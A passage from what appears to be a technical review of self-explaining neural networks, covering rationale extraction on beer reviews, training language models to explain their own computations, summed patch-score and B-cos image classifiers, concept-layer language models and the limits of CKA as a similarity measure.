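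Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so chance could account for much of the variation. The researchers averaged five runs only on two graph datasets, where sharing raised F1 by 3.2 and 1.1 points, less than the standard deviation between runs.

The 2025 paper also shows that a predictor can easily learn from uninformative rationales. The generator kept a roughly random tenth of each review, and a predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on whole reviews classified only about 58% of the same fragments correctly, so they contained little real evidence about the aroma. The high accuracy didn't carry over to new reviews, which suggests that the first predictor had memorised accidental patterns. In normal training, though, the generator gets its feedback from the training reviews, where such patterns appear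 to work.

To counter this, the researchers added a third network, the attacker, which selects words that make the predictor give the wrong label. They then trained the predictor to favor neither label when given those words. If the predictor treats a hyphen as a sign of a negative review, the attacker can select hyphens from positive reviews until the predictor unlearns the association. Adding the attacker to the shared backbone raised F1 in all nine beer settings, by 1.8 to 6.9 points, which suggests that sharing a backbone had not removed all of the degeneration.

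Larger pretrained models select worse rationales. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for BERT, a transformer that Google pretrained on a large amount of text. Sharing features raised BERT's accuracy by 1.7 to 4.0 points and its F1 by 4.0 to 7.5 points on the three beer tasks. But with and without sharing, BERT selected worse rationales than small recurrent networks did. On aroma, the shared version scored 50.2 with a one-layer recurrent network and 39.5 with BERT.

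Yuan and colleagues attribute this to BERT's last layer, where the features of different words in a text are very similar. They measured far less variation between words there than in earlier layers. A generator that uses the last layer's features therefore has trouble distinguishing important words from unimportant ones. Froyo, the image model with an explanation head on a frozen backbone, may have produced poor explanations for a similar reason, since its head also received only the last layer's output.

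Their solution is to split one BERT so that the first seven layers select the words and the remaining five predict the label. Together with extra training losses, this raised F1 on appearance, aroma and palate from 31.8, 39.5 and 33.7 with a fully shared BERT to 56.8, 64.0 and 50.2. Accuracy was higher on appearance and palate but 2.5 points lower on aroma. The split seems to matter more than the extra losses, because F1 was still between 47.1 and 59.5 without them.

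The design may weaken the main advantage of rationale extraction, which is that discarded words can't affect the prediction. By the seventh layer, the features of the kept words already contain information from the rest of the text. If the upper layers use those features, as they would in an ordinary BERT, discarded words can still affect the prediction.

Separate networks are also still used. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) presents the generator and the predictor as two components and adds knowledge distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs.

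### Training on written explanations

Older experiments trained one model to produce both a label and an explanation in ordinary sentences. In 2018, Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues released e-SNLI, which adds human-written explanations to a large set of sentence pairs. Models must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A network trained on labels and explanations was 84.0% accurate, the same as one trained on labels alone.

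In *Distilling Step-by-Step* (2023), Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues trained a 220-million-weight version of the language model T5 to output either a label or an explanation, depending on a prefix in the input. Training on both, rather than on labels alone, raised accuracy from 88.4% to 89.5% on the e-SNLI pairs and from 43.6% to 49.6% on ANLI, a harder set. A language model with 540 billion weights wrote the explanations, so some of the gain probably came from the larger model's knowledge.

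In both experiments, the target explanations justified the correct label but did not necessarily reflect how the trained network reached its prediction. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, instead derived the targets from the model's own behaviour. They hid one word of the input at a time and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell. The word that caused the largest fall when hidden became the target explanation. In other versions, the model had to repeat the input with this word blanked out, or replace the word so that the prediction would change.

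Doi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Tulu 2, an open language model. They counted an explanation as faithful if editing the input based on that explanation changed the prediction. When the models classified social media posts by sentiment and named the most important word, the share of faithful explanations rose from 12.0% to 30.0% in the smaller model and from 14.0% to 25.5% in the larger one. Even the target explanations passed this test only about a third of the time, because hiding a single word often isn't enough to change a prediction.

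The paper reports no significant drop in classification accuracy, but its figures include several large drops. On news topics, training to name the important word lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 53.2% in the smaller model and from 81.5% to 59.7% in the larger one. Accuracy fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of two models, three tasks and three kinds of explanation, and the average change across all 18 was a loss of 4.5 points. Each test set has about 5,000 examples, so drops of 20 points are too large to be sampling error.

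The training loss covered only the explanations, and nothing except some general instruction data constrained the predictions. The CLIP models trained on the explanation loss alone had the same weakness and lost far more accuracy. Training on the correct labels instead brought both Tulu models to about 90% on all three tasks. The study didn't train a model on labels and explanations together, which would have tested whether the two objectives compete.

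Unstable predictions may also have inflated the faithfulness scores, since removing a word changes a less certain prediction more easily. Consistent with this, training the smaller model on correct news labels reduced the share of faithful explanations from 24.8% to 12.7%.

### Whether a model explains itself better than others can

If a model's explanations draw on the features behind its own predictions, it should be easier to train the model to explain itself than to explain another model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training several language models to explain the same target, Llama-3.1-8B.

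Most of their explanations concern directions in the target's internal features. A separate tool, the sparse autoencoder, finds many directions that each tend to respond to one kind of text, such as names of cities. An existing database provides a short description of each direction. The explainer receives a direction in place of a word and learns to write its description. Another language model then rates how well the new description matches the one in the database. The table shows these ratings converted to a 0–100 scale.

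The second column of scores tests the explainers on something they didn't train on, the target's complete activations at a given word. Each score is the correlation between the activity the description predicts and the real activity, multiplied by 100.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Held-out directions | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
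| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training direction | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B explained itself better than Qwen3-8B explained it, and the gap was much larger on complete activations. But two closely related models explained Llama-3.1-8B about as well as it explained itself. These were Llama-3-8B, the previous version, and the Instruct model, which is Llama-3.1-8B after further training to follow instructions. Both have features very similar to Llama-3.1-8B's, whereas Qwen3-8B's are almost unrelated and need a trained translation layer. The advantage therefore seems to come from similar features, with little or nothing added by being the same model.

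With Gemma-2-9B as the target, a related instruction-trained model scored 57.1, clearly better than the target's own 43.5. An unrelated Llama model scored 34.5. Li and colleagues suggest that the general abilities gained from instruction training outweighed the slight difference in features.

They found larger advantages when models had to predict the effects of an intervention. In one task, the explainer predicted how the target's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. Qwen3-8B was completely right about itself in 83.4% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B was right about Qwen in 58.1%. With Llama as the target, Llama scored 63.8% and Qwen 56.7%. Neither comparison includes closely related models, so similar features could again account for the difference.

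In all these experiments, the target is a fixed copy and only the explainer changes. The "self-explaining" model starts with the target's weights, but training changes them while the model continues to describe the original. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. Because the target stays fixed, the experiments also can't show whether learning to explain changes a model's own answers.

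### Explanations that follow the model's current behaviour

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what happens to those answers. They trained Qwen3-8B to state how its response would change if a part of the input, the cue, were missing. They used three tasks:

- **Hints:** the model answers a multiple-choice question, and the cue is a suggested answer such as "Hint: A".
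- **Moral judgements:** the model decides whether the author of a Reddit post behaved badly, and the cue is a system prompt that changes how the story is framed.
- **Refusals:** the model complies with a request or refuses it, and the cue describes the user's role, for example as a teacher.

The researchers obtained the correct explanations by running the original model with and without the cue. They then trained it on the loss

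$$\mathcal{L}(M) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_M(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{M_0}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term trains the current model M to give the explanation e when asked the question q about the cue. The second, the behaviour regulariser, measures how far M's probabilities for an ordinary response y to the input x have moved from those of the original model M₀. The weight λ is normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes the regulariser.

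The regulariser plays the same role as the prediction loss in joint training, but its targets are the original model's responses, whether or not they are correct. Drift, a change in the model's responses, is the counterpart of lost accuracy here. During training on the hint task, the regularised model kept both of its original answers, with and without the hint, on about 86% of questions, compared with about 54% without the regulariser. Drift can be an improvement, for example when a model stops following wrong hints.

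Drift makes some training explanations out of date. Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it, so the target explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the trained model answers B in both cases, the correct explanation is that removing the hint would not change the answer. Guo and colleagues tested held-out examples where the two explanations differ. The regularised model's explanation matched its current behaviour in 79% of these cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, although it was never trained on explanations of that behaviour. Without the regulariser, explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than the current model's.

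One possible reason is that the new behaviour was easier to explain. To check, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the regularised model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained the regularised model correctly in 78.5% of cases, compared with about 88% for the regularised model itself.

In another test, they trained the model to answer nonsense questions about invented science while it learned explanations only for the normal hint task. It then correctly explained 90.5% of its responses to the nonsense questions. A model without the nonsense training could predict these responses only at chance. Both results suggest that the explanations draw on whatever currently produces the answers.

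The effect depends on details of training in ways the researchers can't yet fully explain. It disappeared at the lowest learning rate they tried. When they fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, which restrict how the weights can change, it appeared only with larger adapters.

The paper reports general accuracy for two models, both of which were also trained on other text. The model with hint explanations fell from 73.0% to 72.3% on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. This is weak evidence of preserved accuracy, because the hint task uses MMLU questions and the regulariser ties the model to its original answers on most of them. School mathematics problems are a better test because the explanation training didn't cover them. Accuracy on these fell from 87.3% to 85.6% in the hint model and to 82.6% in the refusal model. The refusal model also lost 6.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions,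 though both models gained more than three points on a test of pronoun resolution. The paper has no control trained on the other text alone, so the explanations may not have caused any of these changes.

### What activation patching shows about shared computation

Guo and colleagues also tested whether answers and explanations depend on the same internal activity. They chose pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question but not to the other. While the model processed one question, the target, they replaced its activations at one layer and one word with those from the other question, the source. This technique is called activation patching. They measured its effect as

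$$\mathrm{NLD} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{target}}}{\ell_{\text{source}} - \ell_{\text{target}}}$$

where ℓ is the logit for the output in question. If the logit is 2 for the target, 6 for the source and 4 after patching, the effect is 0.5, which means that the patch moved the output halfway to the source's.

The researchers measured the effect of each patch on the model's answer and, separately, on its explanation. Across layers and words, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the regularised model, 0.527 without the regulariser, and 0.20 in the original model, which had no explanation training. So in the regularised model, largely the same places matter for both the answer and the explanation.

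Qwen processes text from left to right, so its activations for a question are the same whether a request for an answer or an explanation follows. Both outputs can therefore use the same features even before explanation training. The higher correlation suggests that regularised training makes the explanation depend on the features that already determine the answer.

However, patching replaces thousands of numbers at once. The answer and the explanation could depend on different numbers at the same layer and word, and the correlation would still be high. A finer test would change only the numbers that affect the answer and check whether the explanation changes too.

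The evidence is also weaker for the answer the model would give without the hint, which a complete explanation has to include. Patches that affected this answer had a corresponding effect on the explanation only when the source was the question whose answer depends on the hint. Guo and colleagues do not explain this difference between the two patching directions, and they note that the test is noisier because the patched words differ between the two prompts.

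## Accuracy against ordinary networks on benchmarks

Few self-explaining designs have been tested in experiments as controlled as those with CLIP or the beer reviews. For most, the evidence is a comparison of finished models on a public benchmark, usually ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. These comparisons include the stricter designs that compute the prediction from the explanation. In some comparisons, the self-explaining model is more accurate than the ordinary network.

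### Predicting with a sum of patch scores

One such result comes from Fan and colleagues. They removed a ViT's class token and gave each of the 196 patches its own score for every class. The logit for a class y is the sum of the patches' scores Φ for it:

$$f_y(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{196} \Phi_{i,y}(x)$$

The usual classification loss applies to these sums. On its own, it would leave the individual scores almost arbitrary.

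A second branch narrows the choice. Training draws a random set S of patches, with the same preference for very small and very large sets as in AutoGnothi, and runs the same network on those patches alone. The visible patches get new scores, which add up to the network's logit for the partial picture. The explanation loss compares this logit with the sum of the scores that the same patches had in the full picture:

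$$\ell_{\text{shap}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in S} \Phi_{i,y}(x_S) - \sum_{i \in S} \Phi_{i,y}(x)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here x_S is the partial picture and y is a randomly chosen class. Training minimises the classification loss plus λ times this loss. It needs no separate surrogate, because the classifier itself trains on partial pictures. It also needs no final correction, because the scores add up to the full logit by design and a picture with no patches has a logit of zero.

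Suppose a picture has two patches and the logit for "cow" is 4, with a score of 3 for patch A and 1 for patch B. If A alone gives a logit of 2 and B alone gives 0, these scores are the exact Shapley values. The explanation loss is still 1 whichever patch is hidden, since (2 − 3)² = (0 − 1)² = 1. It would reach zero only if A alone gave 3 and B alone gave 1, so that neither patch's contribution depended on the other. If gradients flow through both branches, as the formula allows, training can lower the loss either by improving the estimates or by making the network treat patches more independently. The classification loss works against the second change whenever combinations of patches help to identify the object.

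With this design, ViT-B reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.0% for the ordinary version, and both versions needed 17.6 billion operations per image. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, reached 76.3% with the design and 75.3% without it.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of learning to explain. Fan and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet, trained them further on ImageNet, and compared them with the originals. The extra training alone could account for some or all of the gain. A fair control would fine-tune the same summed design for equally long with λ at zero, but the ImageNet table doesn't include one. The modified ResNet-50 also used 6.6 billion operations instead of 4.1 billion, because the researchers ran its last stage at a higher resolution to get a 14 by 14 grid of scores instead of the usual 7 by 7. The higher resolution may also have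 improved accuracy.

Their results on matching images with captions support the same conclusion. They fine-tuned a CLIP model on one collection of captioned images and tested it on two others. The self-explaining version retrieved the right image first for 42.1% of captions on MS COCO and 70.8% on Flickr30k, compared with 42.2% and 71.2% for the original. When the additional training did not use the test's own dataset, the self-explaining version no longer outperformed the original, but it was about as accurate.

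In *One For All*, Naouar, Vogt and colleagues ran the control that the ImageNet table lacks, on nine medical datasets. Their model also adds up patch scores, but it gives each patch one score for when it is visible and another for when it is hidden. It is trained with the ordinary classification loss, a loss for classifying partly masked images correctly, and a loss for keeping the scores consistent under masking. The control has the same architecture but is trained with only the classification loss.

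Average accuracy over the nine datasets was 88.5% with the two extra losses, 88.6% without them and 88.3% for an ordinary ViT-B. The largest drop was on breast ultrasound, from 91.0% to 88.5%, but that test set has only 156 images, so the difference is four images. Neither the sum nor the explanation training clearly reduced accuracy. However, training on masked images is a form of data augmentation and could have offset a small drop in accuracy from the explanation objective.

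### Why the same sum costs BagNet more

Adding up patch scores predates these models, and it used to reduce accuracy. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a modified ResNet-50 that scores small patches of an image and averages the results. BagNet replaces many of ResNet-50's 3 by 3 filters, which combine neighbouring positions, with 1 by 1 filters, which don't. In the largest version, each patch's features depend on 33 by 33 pixels of a 224 by 224 image.

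The correct label is among BagNet's five best guesses for 87.6% of test images. Its single best guess is right 63.5% of the time according to Fan and colleagues, almost 12 points less often than an ordinary ResNet-50's. BagNet is also slower, processing 155 images per second compared with ResNet-50's 570, because it has to keep a finer grid of positions through more of its layers.

BagNet identified tench, a large fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. In one image, it mistook pieces of cucumber for a Granny Smith apple, and the patches do look like the edge of an apple. A network that combined distant parts of the picture, which BagNet does not do, could have corrected such mistakes. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle would.

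Fan and colleagues' transformer also sums contributions from each patch, but these aren't restricted in the same way, because attention mixes information between patches. The network could detect a cow using the whole picture and then assign 1/196 of the cow logit to every patch, or the whole logit to a patch in the corner. It could compute almost anything an ordinary ViT can, so there is little reason for the sum to reduce accuracy.

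This also changes what a patch score means. In BagNet, a high score for "cow" comes from evidence within that patch's 33 by 33 pixels, and editing the rest of the picture doesn't change it. In the transformer, as in SAP-ViT, a high score at the cow's head could come from the grass. The sum is exact in both models, but it divides the logit among parts of the image only in BagNet. Brendel and Bethge objected to earlier heatmaps computed from features of the whole image because it is unclear how they relate to the pixels. Ji and colleagues likewise warn that a separate structure for contributions doesn't guarantee meaningful attributions, since the intermediate values may depend on interactions between features.

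In Fan and colleagues' model, the explanation loss has to connect the scores to the image. It does this by training the scores to predict what the network would output if only some patches were visible. A particular map predicts these outputs well only if the remaining error is small, and classification accuracy does not show how large that error is.

Results for DINOv2, a family of ViTs, suggest that averaging patch features is not enough by itself to make the object reliably score above the background. DINOv2's classification head uses both the class token and the mean of the patch features, so the patches directly affect the prediction. Yet across the eight DINOv2 versions that Schaffer and colleagues tested, the share of images in which the object scored above the background ranged from 41.1% to 97.9%. This is only indirect evidence about a model without a class token, because DINOv2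 can rely on that token for much of its prediction.

Using only local evidence lowers accuracy much less on some tasks than on ImageNet. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) cut chest X-rays of 512 by 512 pixels into 64 squares, ran an ordinary convolutional network on each square separately and averaged the logits. They also trained the same network on whole images with the same data and settings, which makes this one of the fairest comparisons of its kind. The measure was AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with a finding above a random one without it. The local model scored 0.907 and the ordinary one 0.908 on the ten findings for which radiologists had also marked the location.

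The gap was wider on all 14 labels, where the local model's AUROC was 0.902 against 0.911. It also found fewer of the true cases (76.3% against 79.8%), and the loss was largest for pneumonia. Each square is an eighth of the image's width, about the same proportion as BagNet's patches, so the size of the region can't explain why BagNet lost so much more. Many chest findings are probably visible in one place, while telling 1,000 kinds of object apart often requires seeing their overall shape. Consistent with this, Wienholt and colleagues found a slightly larger gap on photographs with several objects than on X-rays. The comparison with BagNet is loose, though, because AUROC and accuracy are different scales.

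### Interactions, prototypes and B-cos networks

Several other designs restrict more of the computation than the final sum. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) computes exact Shapley values in the same run that produces the prediction. Its units represent Harsanyi interactions, which are effects that appear only when every patch in a particular set is present. The network's output is a sum of these effects, and dividing each one equally among its patches gives the Shapley values. In the earlier two-patch example, the effects are 0.4 for patch A, 0.2 for patch B and 0.3 for the two together, so the Shapley value for A is 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55.

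ProtoPNet, from 2019, learns a set of typical image patches, called prototypes, for each class. It compares regions of a new picture with these prototypes and adds up the similarities. For example, it might classify a bird as a cardinal because its head resembles a stored cardinal's head, though people may not see the same resemblance. 𝒳-DNNs, from 2021, are ordinary networks without bias terms, the constants that layers normally add to their outputs. Without these terms, a single gradient computation gives attributions that add up to the class score.

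B-cos networks also remove the bias terms, and they change the basic operation of a layer. An ordinary unit multiplies its input x by weights w and adds up the products. A B-cos unit computes

$$f(x; w) = |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\; \hat{w}^{\top} x$$

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1 and cos(x, w) measures how closely the two point in the same direction. With B = 1, this is an ordinary unit with scaled weights. With B = 2, a poor match counts for less: if the cosine is 0.5, the output falls from 0.5 to 0.25 times the length of x, while a perfect match still gives the full length. Training therefore pushes the weights to resemble patterns in the input.

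For any given picture, a B-cos network is equivalent to multiplying the pixels by one matrix W(x), and the class score is exactly the sum of the pixels' contributions. This holds even in a B-cos ViT, because the sum can be traced back through the attention layers to the pixels. But W(x) depends on the picture, so removing a pixel that contributes 2 would not necessarily lower the score by 2.

Training such networks from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, converted ordinary networks that were already trained. They rewrote each network as an equivalent B-cos network with B = 1, then set B to 2 and the biases to zero, and fine-tuned it to recover the lost accuracy.

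The table gives ImageNet accuracies and costs as Fan and colleagues report them.

| Design | Backbone | Accuracy (%) | Operations (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | ViT-B | 75.0 | 17.6 |
| Summed patch scores with Shapley loss | ViT-B | 76.8 | 17.6 |
| B-cos, trained from scratch | ViT-B | 74.4 | 17.6 |
| B-cos, converted | ViT-B | 75.3 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary network | ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 4.1 |
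| Summed patch scores with Shapley loss | ResNet-50 | 76.3 | 6.6 |
| B-cos, trained from scratch | ResNet-50 | 75.9 | 4.3 |
| B-cos, converted | ResNet-50 | 76.5 | 4.3 |
| 𝒳-DNN | ResNet-50 | 72.9 | 4.1 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| HarsanyiNet | Own design | 67.1 | 6.1 |
| BagNet | Own design | 63.5 | 16.4 |

Designs that fine-tune a fully trained network match or slightly exceed the accuracy of ordinary networks. Designs that limit which patches can interact, or how they interact, are far less accurate. This pattern fits the argument about local features, but the two groups also differ in how much training they had. The converted B-cos network is the most accurate ResNet-50 in the table, and it needs much less computation than the summed design.

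### How strong the ordinary network is

The ordinary networks in this table are less accurate than their architectures allow. The software library Torchvision offers two sets of ImageNet weights for ResNet-50. The older set reaches 76.1%, and the newer one, from longer training with stronger data augmentation, reaches 80.9%. ViT-B can also do much better than 75.0%, since the DeiT training recipe brought it to 81.8% in 2021 using ImageNet alone. Fan and colleagues' self-explaining models beat the baselines in their table but not these better-trained versions.

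Arya and colleagues converted both sets of ResNet-50 weights to B-cos networks. Accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.5% with the older set and fell from 80.9% to 77.3% with the newer one. The choice of starting weights therefore determines whether B-cos networks appear slightly more accurate than ordinary ones or 3.6 points less accurate.

The better starting weights produced a better B-cos network, but most of their 4.8-point advantage disappeared. Perhaps B-cos layers can't use what the longer training added. Or the fine-tuning, which used a different recipe, may have undone some of it, which could also happen to an ordinary network. Fine-tuning an ordinary ResNet-50 from the newer weights with the same recipe would help separate these explanations.

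Arya and colleagues converted twelve networks, of which five became more accurate, one stayed the same and six became less accurate, with an average change of −0.1 points. Small ResNets and DenseNets gained up to 1.9 points. The only clearly stronger original, a ResNet-50, lost the most, and no other network lost more than 1.0 points. So conversion usually loses little accuracy when the original network has room to improve.

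### Concepts and small datasets

Researchers have mostly tested designs that explain through concepts on easier benchmarks. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reported 99.11% on handwritten digits without their stability penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty they tried. Almost any reasonable network does well on this dataset, so a loss of accuracy would be hard to detect. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their model reached 78.56%, which they considered on par for its size. Larger ordinary networks already exceeded 95% at the time. On criminal risk scores, they compared their model's 82.02% with 78.54% for logistic regression, a much simpler method than an ordinary neural network.

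The same design did worse when other researchers ran it. In *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts*, Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2025) trained it on six datasets, four of them records of students' activity in online courses. Its accuracy averaged 72.8% when the explanation used the raw input features and 77.9% when it used learned concepts, compared with 80.2% for an ordinary network.

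It is hard to know how much of this gap comes from the design, because researchers normally tune their own model more carefully than the older ones they compare it with. Wienholt and colleagues ran ProtoPNet on chest X-rays with its default settings and found that it performed close to chance, although it reaches 72.3% on ImageNet. They treated this as a failed training run and left ProtoPNet out of their main comparison.

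InterpretCC, the new design in Swamy and colleagues' study, selects a few groups of input features for each case and predicts from those groups alone. It averaged 83.5% on the same six datasets, higher than the ordinary network. But this average uses the best result from several ways of grouping the features in each dataset, while there was no such choice for the ordinary network. Taking the best of several noisy results raises the average even if none of the groupings is really better.

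A similar selection happens between papers. A researcher whose self-explaining model loses five points of accuracy has good reason to keep adjusting it or not to publish it. Papers that report no loss are therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests, particularly when the margins are about a point.

In other concept designs, the reported accuracy is for a prediction made without using the explanation. FLINT, which Jayneel Parekh and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a classifier together with an interpreter that turns the classifier's hidden layers into a small set of attributes and predicts the classifier's output from them. On small image datasets, the classifier was about as accurate as the same network trained alone, but it does not use the attributes to make its own predictions. In 2022, Anirban Sarkar and colleagues added a concept module to standard image backbones and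 trained both parts together.

A concept bottleneck removes this second route. The model first predicts concepts that people have labelled, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food, and then computes the label from these concepts alone. In *CLMN* (2025), BERT reached 65.35% accuracy when predicting through the concepts and 69.26% when predicting directly, a difference of 3.9 points. The paper's claim of almost no lost accuracy refers to the direct prediction, which it shows alongside the reasoning through concepts. A user who wants the explanation to determine the answer has to accept the lower accuracy.

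*Toward Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation With Shapley Additive Self-Attribution* (2025) presents SASANet, a network trained so that its internal contributions converge to the Shapley values of its own output. The paper describes SASANet's performance as comparable with that of commonly used ordinary models. This claim is hard to weigh because "comparable" in this literature can mean a gap of anywhere from 0.001 AUROC, as with the X-ray model, to several points of accuracy.

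### Language models with a concept layer

In 2026, concept designs reached the scale of general language models. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model with eight billion weights that can trace each piece of text it generates to concepts, to its input and to similar training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. A concept layer sits between the backbone and the output head. It expresses the backbone's features as a sum of contributions from named concepts plus a remainder, so the logit for each possible next token y splits exactly:

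$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the remainder, which no concept accounts for. If "sports" contributes 3 to the logit of the word "goal", "news report" contributes 1 and the remainder is 2, the logit is 6.

This design is less restrictive than a strict bottleneck because the remainder lets useful information that the concepts miss affect the prediction. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how much the named concepts explain. Madsen and colleagues measured this separately and found that more of the prediction went through the concepts in larger training runs. As in Fan and colleagues' ViT, the split is exact at the end of the network, after the backbone has combined information from the whole text.

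On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability on accuracy, because the models also differ in other ways. Steerling-8B had less training, which would lower any model's scores, and it is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked words, whereas most language models learn to predict the next one. Unlike ordinary models, though, it had help from an annotation system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of its training text with over 33,000 concepts.

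In a more controlled comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained next-word and diffusion models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. For each kind of model, the layer shifted the scaling exponents by a small fixed amount. These exponents describe how the best use of computation changes as training grows. The researchers conclude that the penalty for interpretability does not increase with scale.

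That conclusion depends on which exponents moved. If the loss itself fell with a slightly smaller exponent, even a fixed shift would slowly widen the relative gap between the two kinds of model. The concept layer's share of the weights shrinks as models grow. It is 4% in Steerling-8B, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to drop below 1% in the largest models, though their own model has only eight billion weights. Comparing Steerling-8B with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text with the same computation, would directly measure any loss of accuracy at that size.

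## What similarity measures show about the shared features

A network that predicts and explains well may still use different features for each task, because a large backbone can hold both sets. *Gnothi Seauton* argues that the features overlap and supports this with CKA, which measures how similarly two sets of features arrange the same inputs. By this measure, AutoGnothi's features were closer to the original classifier's than those of the other explainers tested. This is weaker evidence of overlap than it seems, partly because of how CKA works and partly because AutoGnothi's design guarantees some of the similarity.

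### How to calculate CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing layers of neural networks. Two networks can store the same information in different units, so CKA doesn't try to match individual features. It compares how similar each network makes every pair of inputs. The usual version, linear CKA, takes four steps:

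1. Run the same n inputs through both networks. Put the features from one layer of each network in a table with a row for every input and a column for every feature. Call the tables X and Y.
2. Centre both tables by subtracting each column's mean from the column.
3. For every pair of inputs, multiply their rows of X feature by feature and add up the products. The results form an n by n table of similarities, K = XXᵀ. Do the same with Y to get L = YYᵀ.
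4. Multiply the matching entries of K and L, add up the products, and divide by the overall size of the two tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

The double bars with an F stand for the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is 1 when K and L are proportional and 0 when no feature in X correlates with any feature in Y.

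Rotating a network's features leaves its similarity table unchanged. Multiplying all the features by the same number multiplies the table by a constant, which CKA divides out. Neither change affects CKA, but stretching some features more than others does.

This sensitivity to stretching is deliberate, even though the next layer of a network can undo a stretch. Kornblith and colleagues proved that, except in special cases, a measure that ignores stretching can't tell sets of features apart once there are at least as many features as inputs. They also note that stretching the features changes how a network learns, while rotating them generally doesn't.

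Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, warn against using measures that ignore rotations on a classifier's outputs. Suppose one classifier is certain a picture shows a cow whenever another is certain it shows a sheep, and vice versa. Swapping the cow and sheep columns in one classifier's outputs makes them identical to the other's, so CKA is 1 even though the classifiers disagree about every picture.

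### Similar features with different information

A small example shows how CKA can miss information needed for a prediction. Suppose a layer stores two numbers for each picture. One is the brightness, 10 for a bright picture and −10 for a dark one. The other is 1 for a cow and −1 for a sheep. With one picture of each combination, both numbers already average zero across the four pictures, and the similarity table is as follows.

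| | Bright cow | Bright sheep | Dark cow | Dark sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright cow | 101 | 99 | −99 | −101 |
| Bright sheep | 99 | 101 | −101 | −99 |
| Dark cow | −99 | −101 | 101 | 99 |
| Dark sheep | −101 | −99 | 99 | 101 |

Suppose a second network stores only the brightness. Every entry in its similarity table is 100 or −100, almost the same as in the first network's table. CKA between the two networks is 160,000 / (400.02 × 400) = 0.99995, but the second network has no information about the animal, so no head could use its features to predict the animal better than chance.

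Other changes to the features have the opposite effect:

| Features in the second network | CKA with the original | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers, rotated or all multiplied by 5 | 1 | 100% |
| Brightness only | 0.99995 | 50% |
| Animal only | 0.01 | 100% |
| Both numbers, with the animal number multiplied by 10 | 0.71 | 100% |

Brightness counts 10,000 times as much as the animal number in the similarity measure, because its variance is 100 times as large and the formula squares the variances. A classification head can put a large weight on the animal number, so the number's small variance doesn't matter for the prediction.

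Real networks can also keep important information in directions with little variance. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) split the features of trained image networks into principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the features vary along them. The variance along a component did not directly reflect how much useful information it contained.

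### AutoGnothi's comparison

*Gnothi Seauton* measured CKA between the backbone features of the original model and those of several explainers, for ViT-base and BERT-base. AutoGnothi scored highest for both. The scores are in a figure, and neither the paper's text nor the caption gives the values or specifies which layers were compared.

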